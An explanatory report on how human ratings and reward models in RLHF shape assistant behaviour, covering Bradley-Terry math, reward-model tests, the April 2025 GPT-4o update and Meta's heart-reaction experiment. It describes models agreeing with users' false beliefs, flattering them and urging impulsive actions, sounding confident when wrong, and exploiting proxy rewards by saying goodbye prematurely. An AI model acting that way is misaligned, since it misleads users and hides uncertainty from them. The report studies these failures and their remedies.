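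Raters apparently don't form large opposing groups over warmth whose preferences cancel out. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, which allowed Movva and colleagues to measure how much individuals differed. Annotators differed most over lists, which they strongly preferred to paragraphs overall, although an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Answers that focused on emotions, empathy and well-being were among the least divisive, with an average effect close to zero on this measure. However, this feature partly describes an answer's topic, and an annotator who asked about bicycle routes may not have needed empathy.

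Length and formatting have clearer and usually larger effects than warmth in these datasets. After adjustment for length, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points in Arena, and narrative prose lowered it by 48 points in Community Alignment. Raters may take a bulleted list as a sign of competence, or they may only find it easier to read. It is hard to see why they would take it as a sign of kindness or honesty.

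Length is harder to classify. A rater might take an AI's long answer as a sign of care, as people may with a long reply from a person, and length would then be a display of character. Chen and colleagues' participants said whether longer answers seemed factual, helpful and so on, but not whether they seemed more caring or conscientious. Their ratings support the idea that length makes an answer look better informed, but it is still unclear whether it also makes the assistant look like a better person.

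### Why the choices do not reveal the reasons

The largest effects can be the most misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and found that people had asked for formal outfit ideas or help building a website, and the losing answer talked about thrift shops or renewable energy for web hosting. This suggests that the annotators were rejecting unrequested advice about sustainability rather than environmentalism itself, which is consistent with 75% of them placing themselves in the political center or on the left.

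In the same dataset, answers that framed things optimistically gained 12 points. The full description of this feature adds that these answers omit "social and systemic critique", and practical answers that did not turn the request into an ethical or political discussion gained 36 points. Annotators may therefore have liked the optimistic answers mainly because they did not lecture, rather than because they were cheerful.

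Raters' own explanations help only a little in identifying what they reward. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained why they chose a response, and 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features that the algorithm had found in the pair, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. The features therefore correspond to things people notice. In PRISM, however, the reasons participants gave closely followed their own impressions of an answer and had little connection with its measurable features. A reason such as "it was helpful" describes the rater's impression without identifying what in the answer produced it.

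None of the three studies recorded what raters thought of the speaker, so none can show that the wording affected raters' choices by giving them an impression of the speaker's character.

Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn that raters disfavor mentions of sustainability without learning why, and then penalize any mention of it, even in answers to people who asked about it.

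## How training absorbs and enlarges raters' biases

A reward model is trained to produce scores that reproduce the raters' choices, so one that penalized every mention of sustainability would be doing what its training requires. The policy then learns from those scores and can end up showing a feature much more often than raters preferred it. Two short formulas describe these steps and show when a small bias stays small and when it grows.

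### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a number, its reward. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

This S-shaped curve, the logistic function, is the one Sharma and colleagues used to weigh features of responses. In it, e is about 2.718.

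| Reward gap | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 73% |
| 1.8 | 86% |
| 3.0 | 95% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A 69% chance means odds of about 2.2 to 1. The odds equal e^gap, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and no particular score means an answer is good enough.

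To train the reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose raters choose A over B a share *p* of the time, and the reward model predicts a share *q*. Training maximizes

*p* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

which is largest when *q* equals *p*. If raters choose A 69% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, whatever their reasons were.

This formula has no term for truth or safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that among answers to clinical cases, a higher Bradley-Terry preference was associated with worse ratings on safety-critical qualities, whether the case descriptions were short or long. The preferred answers were also systematically longer.

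### Why a display gets its own weight

Suppose raters compare two correct answers that differ only in wording, one confident and one hedged, and choose the confident one 69% of the time. A reward model that scored only correctness would give both the same reward and predict 50%. It can fit the choices better by raising the confident answer's reward until the gap reaches 0.8, which predicts 69%. Because the model scores each answer separately and the two differ only in wording, the extra 0.8 has to come from the confident wording.

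If the reward model simply adds up features, it gives confidence a weight of 0.8, separate from its weight on correctness. Collecting more comparisons between right and wrong answers would improve the estimate of the weight on correctness, but it would not remove the weight on confidence. Real reward models are neural networks, which can weight confidence more heavily on one topic than on another, but training also pushes them to reproduce the raters' choices.

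A reward model can also give weight to a display that no rater cares about. In a hypothetical set of pairs, one answer is right and the other wrong, and one is confident and the other hedged. Raters ignore the wording and choose the right answer 73% of the time, but the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the confident answer is right in 70% of the pairs, it wins 59% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives confidence a weight of about 0.37. The model has learned a cue that was valid in the data, but it will apply the same weight to questions where confident answers are usually wrong.

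Such preferences can also come from the language models that developers turn into reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

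### How far the policy moves

The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, called the base policy, is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability, and it averages these over the responses the new policy gives. If the policy hasn't changed, the penalty is zero. Training therefore aims to maximize

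average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

where β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

With two possible responses, the policy has reached the best balance when moving a little more probability from one to the other would gain nothing. Such a move gains the reward gap between the responses. It costs 1/β times the difference in how far the two have already moved, measured by ln(new probability / base probability). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

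new odds = base odds × e^(β × reward gap)

With any number of responses, the same reasoning gives

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of base probability × e^(β × reward) over all the responses. Dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia write the formula this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) instead uses β for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β in that paper means less change. Its method substitutes the same optimum into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the arithmetic also applies to it, at least in the ideal case.

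### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a reward model gives an answer 1.0 for being correct and 0.8 for sounding confident. The gap of 0.2 implies that a rater prefers a correct, hedged answer to a wrong, confident one only 55% of the time. Still, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

If every answer the model can give to a question is wrong, correctness adds nothing to any answer's score, and the only difference is the 0.8 for confidence. Training then multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2, when β is 1, and by e^2.4, or about 11, when β is 3.

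| Confident share before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 92% |
| 20% | 36% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The second row could describe a model that usually hedges when it doesn't know the answer to a question. After strong training, it sounds confident on 73% of these questions, so users lose most of the warnings they used to get.

The same training improves accuracy on other questions. If the model starts out giving right and wrong answers equally often, with wording unrelated to accuracy, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 73% when β is 1 and to 95% when β is 3. A developer who measured only accuracy would see a large improvement but miss that the remaining wrong answers now sound more confident.

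The 69% in the first row matches the share of raters who prefer the confident answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that training reproduces raters' preferences like this when β is 1 and the base policy gives every response the same chance. With no penalty, the trained model would always give the response that 51% of raters prefer. Base policies also rarely give responses equal chances. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave nearly all of the probability to one response. Training can therefore distort raters' preferences even if the reward model has captured them perfectly.

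### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues used the formula for the optimum to ask when training makes a policy more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message conveys. For a given prompt, they prove that

change in agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(β × reward), divided by *Z*

The covariance covers the responses the base policy would give. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to have the larger values of e^(β × reward), and negative if corrections do. When each response either agrees or corrects, the result becomes

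change in agreement = *a* × (1 − *a*) × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

where *a* is the share of the base policy's responses that agree, *M*₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing responses, and *M*₀ is the same average among corrections. Agreement rises if *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀.

The formula works for any feature a response either has or lacks, so the confidence example can serve as a check. Half of the base policy's answers are confident. With β at 1, *M*₁ is 2.23, *M*₀ is 1 and *Z* is 1.61. The confident share rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.23 / 1.61, or 0.19, from 50% to 69%.

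If training is weak enough, agreement rises when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap in average reward to the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing response with a correction, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the reward gap.

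Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 95% of them beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 5% are so alarming that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections because losing almost every comparison implies a very large reward gap for the alarming 5%.

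Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement with a false belief because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when people rate responses to their own prompts, so the researchers conjecture that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from separate raters. They did not test the conjecture, though votes from Chatbot Arena fit it.

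### When no amplification follows

Training reduces agreement if corrections have a larger average of e^(β × reward) than agreeing responses do. In that case, more optimization makes the policy more truthful. A policy may become more agreeable on some prompts and less on others, so its overall sycophancy depends on the average across prompts.

Training also leaves agreement unchanged if the base policy never varies. A policy that always corrects a particular misconception has an *a* of 0, so the change is 0 however highly the reward model scores agreement. A policy that answers accurately and consistently on a subject is therefore partly protected.

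Stronger training can also reverse the direction of the change, because a larger β in e^(β × reward) gives the highest-scoring responses much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which a few corrections score extremely well. In an invented example, suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. If half of the base policy's responses agree, that share rises to 60% when β is 0.5 but falls to 3% when β is 2, because the policy then produces mostly the rare high-scoring corrections. Rare agreeing responses with very high scores would have the opposite effect.

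These results assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops early and uses limited data. The link from raters to reward also assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is a demanding condition. For example, if raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Shapira and colleagues constructed a set of choices that breaks this rule. In it, raters lean towards agreement on average, but the fitted rewards favor correction. They also showed that the fitted rewards still lean the same way as the raters if the raters' lean is large compared with the model's errors.

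### Testing the condition on reward models

To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers added pressure from a user to factual questions. In one version, the user asks a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

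All three reward models favored the correction on most prompts, but they gave agreement the higher average reward on about 30% to 40%. The share was similar across the models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. These exceptions are common enough to matter if training optimizes heavily for the reward.

The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, and the instructions for the agreeing ones ruled out any admission that the user might be wrong. The agreeing responses may have sounded more encouraging or more certain. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for that tone.

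A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts what optimization does. The researchers sampled several responses from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of samples, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The design partly guarantees this result, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But it shows that a gap measured on responses written on instruction carries over to responses another model gives without such instructions.

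They also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. One pair of models is not enough to establish that the gap in reward caused the increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

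OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including updates to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and that this "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

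A hypothetical example shows how mixing signals could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 lower than correction, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.8 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, agreement scores 0.24 lower overall and training reduces it. If the same two signals are weighted equally, agreement scores 0.15 higher and training increases it.

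OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that user feedback caused the problem. The company calls it an "early assessment" and gives no figures for the reward signals or their weights. It also doesn't report the obvious test, which was to retrain the model without the thumbs signal. Because OpenAI released several changes together, the feedback may have been the main cause, a minor one, or harmful only in combination with the others. OpenAI says memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

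Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it sided with the users. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing only the updates that do well with users is a kind of training step, whatever reward was used earlier. Choosing the best-liked of several models could therefore favor agreement even without a thumbs signal in training.

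### Changing the weight on users' reactions

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, known as a Love reaction. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

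| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models' tone became more positive and cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Length barely changed, so it can't explain the result. The experiment is therefore unusually direct evidence that training on users' reactions can make a model's manner warmer and that users then react more favorably. However, the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model, so its fall doesn't show that the answers were less accurate.

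The goodbyes show how a reward model can credit the wrong feature. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, presumably mostly because users were grateful for what came before. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the policy began to say goodbye to people who had not finished. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also tended to score appropriate refusals lower, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

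OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses that mentioned the creatures higher than responses to the same problems that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

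OpenAI does not say whether human ratings contributed to the reward, so the case is evidence about how training spreads a style rather than about raters' tastes. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only responses with those instructions earned the reward. Some of the model's outputs then became example answers for later training, which gave the habit another way to spread. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

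## What trained reward models prefer

Researchers can test a reward model without training a policy on it. They give it the same prompt with two responses that differ in one respect, and the model prefers the response it scores higher. Studies so far have used publicly available reward models, so their results may not hold for those that the makers of leading assistants have not released.

### Hedged answers lose points

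*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on responses to questions about capital cities. The model scored plain statements highest (4.03 on average), followed by expressions of certainty (0.82) and hedges such as "I think it's" (−1.86).

The preference data behind this model showed a much milder pattern. Hedged text won about 9% less often than plain text, and plain text did slightly better than emphatic text. If the scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge implies that a rater would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. This comparison is rough because texts in the data differed in many ways that could hide the effect of a hedge, and because one of the four datasets was synthetic.

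Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They made two copies of a response and gave one a score between 7 and 10 and the other a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. Preference data rarely contain such scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so raters are very unlikely to have taught this preference directly. The models may have generalized from penalizing verbal hedges to penalizing low scores, or they may have learned before any preference training to associate high scores with good work.

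Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the problem persists in newer models. They started from a normative ranking, the order in which a reward model that can do the task ought to score four kinds of answer:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

This ranking puts correct answers above wrong ones. Among correct answers, it prefers direct ones because they are more useful. Among wrong answers, it prefers hedged ones because the hedge at least warns the reader. To test the ranking, the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with each answer phrased both as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

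The four sets of questions covered mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of other tasks. Three of the five reward models came from the company Skywork, including one that led a public ranking of reward models. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou had tested. The ranges in the table cover all four sets.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer |
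|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama (8B) | 27.1 points | 1–10% | 27–67% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen (8B) | 23.1 points | 3–24% | 47–63% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen (0.6B) | 30.6 points | 2–10% | 24–32% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama (8B) | 22.6 points | 6–63% | 35–78% |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 27–39% | 32–46% |

All five models generally preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The only exception was AllenAI's model on general knowledge, where the hedged wrong answer won 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, a direct wrong answer beat a hedged correct one more often than not. OpenAssistant's model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it was close to chance even without hedges.

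The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the hedge was warranted. When Skywork's Llama model had identified the correct answer, it preferred the direct version of that answer 93% to 100% of the time, as the ranking requires. But it also preferred the direct version of a wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

The newer models did somewhat better with explicit labels. When Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer, the level that Skywork's Llama model preferred correlated at 0.35 with whether the model had found the correct answer. For OpenAssistant's model, the correlation was about zero.

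The hedge in these tests was a stock phrase that gave no reason for the doubt. A response that explains its doubt, for example by saying why liver disease lowers the safe dose of paracetamol, might score higher. No people judged the pairs, so the experiment measures the reward models' bias but doesn't show whether raters share it.

### Siding with a mistaken user

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to each question, in the form "I think the answer is…". They kept only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it, so any switch to a wrong answer replaced a correct one.

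| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama (8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen (8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Qwen (0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama (8B) | 58% | nearly 100% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The second column should be 0% and the third 100%. The third column shows that some switches have nothing to do with deference. OpenAssistant's model abandoned a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its judgments may be unstable. Skywork's larger Qwen model did this only 4% of the time, so its 24% in the second column is better evidence of sycophancy.

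Deference can also help when the user is right. AllenAI's model accepted the user's correct suggestion 70% to 96% of the time on questions it had got wrong by itself. A reward model that often agrees with users may have learned that users are often right, much as a rater might reasonably favor an answer that matches a well-founded opinion.

### Familiar styles and speakers

Reward models may also favor text that reads as if a particular language model wrote it. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 responses, adjusting for length. A response has more of Llama's style, for example, if Llama assigns it a higher probability than the other models typically do. The researchers then compared this measure with the rewards.

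The correlations were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 for the five reward models. The strongest, from 0.18 to 0.37, were for the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all five reward models favored. Skywork's smallest reward model very slightly penalized the style of its own base model, so this doesn't look like a simple preference for familiar writing. Responses in the favored style may also have been better, but there were no human ratings to check this.

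Dialect can affect scores too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used software to translate test conversations into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. On average, 17 reward models predicted the preferred response 4 percentage points less accurately after translation, and all of them tended to score the translated responses lower. Clumsy translation may be partly responsible. When people had written both versions, six models favored the mainstream version and nine favored the African American one, so the direction of the effect is much less consistent than the translated texts suggest.

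Some preferences are hard to connect with a speaker. On mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model was 24 points more accurate when the correct answer came first in the question than when it came last.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and people have the same preferences about length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites so that being rewritten would not give one version an advantage. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same preference data scored them.

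Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The mismatch was worst for jargon and vagueness, where the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Jargon displays expertise, and the reward models favored it more than people did. In one example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" was replaced with "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in a description of exercise.

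The training data showed only a slight preference for jargon. When only one of two responses used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have amplified this preference, or the jargon may have appeared alongside something else that raters liked. However, the people in the experiment were not the raters who produced the training data, and jargon may have stood out more to them when little else differed between the responses.

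People and reward models each chose the more sycophantic response about half of the time, but often in different pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority about 41% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned when people want agreement. Three AI judges chose the sycophantic response more often than people did, roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

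### Love and freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible single-token response to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, fragment or symbol that a language model handles as one unit. There are few enough tokens to score them all, which is impossible for responses of every length. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

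They also compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website that asks people which of two things they rank higher. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models' agreement with people averaged 0.29, while their agreement with one another averaged 0.55. People put "Universe" first, but the models gave it an average rank of 320. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. So the models seemed to value emotionally warm ideas more than these people did. However, the visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and may not represent people in general.

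In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues replaced striking examples with lists of words that psychologists had already classified. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. These categories are close to competence and warmth. Ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers then compared the typical rank of each kind of word.

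Llama-based models favored agency words more than Gemma-based models did, and communion words less, when the prompt asked for the best thing. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect.

The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring words, which matter most when a policy trains on the scores. The top ten for Gemma-based models contained an average of five communion words, such as "Love", "Compassion" and "Harmony", and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity". Both groups had more communion words than agency words at the top, so Llama-based models leaned towards agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

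### What pretraining leaves behind

Christian and colleagues then found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma language models. It appeared in the probabilities the models gave to agency and communion words, even in versions that had only gone through pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text.

They also compared the language models by rearranging the formula for the best trained policy. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, the formula implies

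reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / base probability)

If Gemma is the base policy and Llama the new one, this log ratio is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities so that words neither model is likely to produce wouldn't dominate the results. In a hypothetical example, if Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, the score is 0.25 × ln(4), or about 0.35. In the actual comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

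Developers might have trained the public reward models differently, so the researchers trained their own on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest early in training, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The shared data brought the models closer together by raising the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families".

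With a second dataset, the researchers varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. But a reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's at 106,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

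A reward model may inherit a preference for warm or capable-sounding words from pretraining, before it sees any rater's choices. The preference alone is therefore not evidence that raters reward warmth or competence. People wrote much of the pretraining text, so an inherited preference may still reflect human ideas about character, but those writers were not judging AI responses.

If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same language model, the same inherited preference can both make some responses more probable at the start and raise their reward.

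### Separating raters from pretraining

A study could separate the influence of the base model from that of the raters' choices by training a reward model for every combination of several base models and several sets of choices. Each reward model would then score pairs of full answers that differ in only one feature, such as a sympathetic sentence. The raters who supplied the training data should judge the same pairs, so that the researchers know what those raters prefer.

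Suppose one group of raters favors sympathetic answers and another is indifferent, choosing them half the time. The table gives invented results for how often each reward model prefers the sympathetic answer.

| | Raters favor sympathy | Raters are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 75% | 60% |
| Base model B | 65% | 50% |

Here, changing the raters moves the result by 15 points and changing the base model moves it by 10. The indifferent raters are important because comparing base models can't reveal a preference that all of them share. If both models in the right-hand column had scored 60%, the base models would not differ, but the 10 points above 50% still couldn't have come from the raters. Testing with more data would show whether the part of the preference that didn't come from the raters fades.

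Existing studies cover parts of this design. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the data, but tested single words and did not measure what the raters behind the data preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on full responses, but used only one collection of training data, and the people were not the raters behind it. The two larger Skywork models in Fein's study had different bases, Llama and Qwen, but the same training process. Hedging reduced their accuracy by 27.1 and 23.1 points, so the choice between those two bases matters little for hedging. The penalty could still come from the preference data or from something both bases learned in pretraining.

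### What one word leaves out

Single words also differ from responses in ways that matter for judgments of character. The word "love" refers to something warm without showing warmth towards the person asking, so a reward model could score it above "freedom" and still score an answer about toothache no higher for sympathizing with the pain. Similarly, the word "success" is about achievement but need not make the speaker sound competent.

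A one-word answer to a question of taste can't be right or wrong either, so the test can't measure how heavily a reward model weighs a kind or confident manner against correctness. That weighting matters when the sympathetic response recommends twelve tablets and the hedged one recommends eight.

In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring responses and found similar themes. But they searched with only one reward model, and many of the results were ungrammatical, such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The KL penalty would make a policy unlikely to write this, however highly the reward model scored it.

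## Ways to make feedback follow outcomes

If a reward model favors confident or flattering wording, a developer can change how people rate responses, the resulting data, the reward model itself, or the objective that trains the policy. Earlier changes address raters' habits before the reward model learns them, while later ones can also remove preferences that did not come from raters, such as those left over from pretraining.

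### Helping raters check

The most direct remedy is to help raters check whether an answer is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, then had crowdworkers judge the accuracy of the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses.

The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

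The researchers then tested what to show people judging the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help. Confident explanations can mislead raters about a fact-check as well as about an answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found that people relied too much on AI explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found no such overreliance when explanations stuck closely to the evidence, but warned that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive.

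With evidence and majority votes, Jain's combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may account for part of the gain, because this round came later and people from earlier rounds could take part. By the last round, unaided crowdworkers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. Checking is also slow, and in the second round people judged about 14 of the harder sentences an hour.

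A developer could record accuracy separately from how much people liked the response, since Jain's crowdworkers judged accuracy alone. Separate questions are not enough by themselves, because Hosking's crowdworkers marked errors separately from quality and still found fewer errors in assertive answers. Asking about correctness first may help, since people in Uhlmann's experiment who judged character first let it affect their judgment of the act.

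Experts know more of the answers, and they may also be better judges of manner. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A developer who wants real sympathy may therefore need skilled raters to judge sympathy as well as accuracy.

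*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats training directly on an expert's scores as too expensive to be practical. Its method instead gives a cheaper AI grader a limited number of the expert's written comments. In the experiment on research proposals, a language model played the expert, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with human experts.

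### Rating after the consequences

A rater who judges an answer immediately has to predict its consequences, often using information from the answer itself. A policy can therefore earn a higher rating by making that prediction more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so they have a language model simulate what the user does next and what happens.

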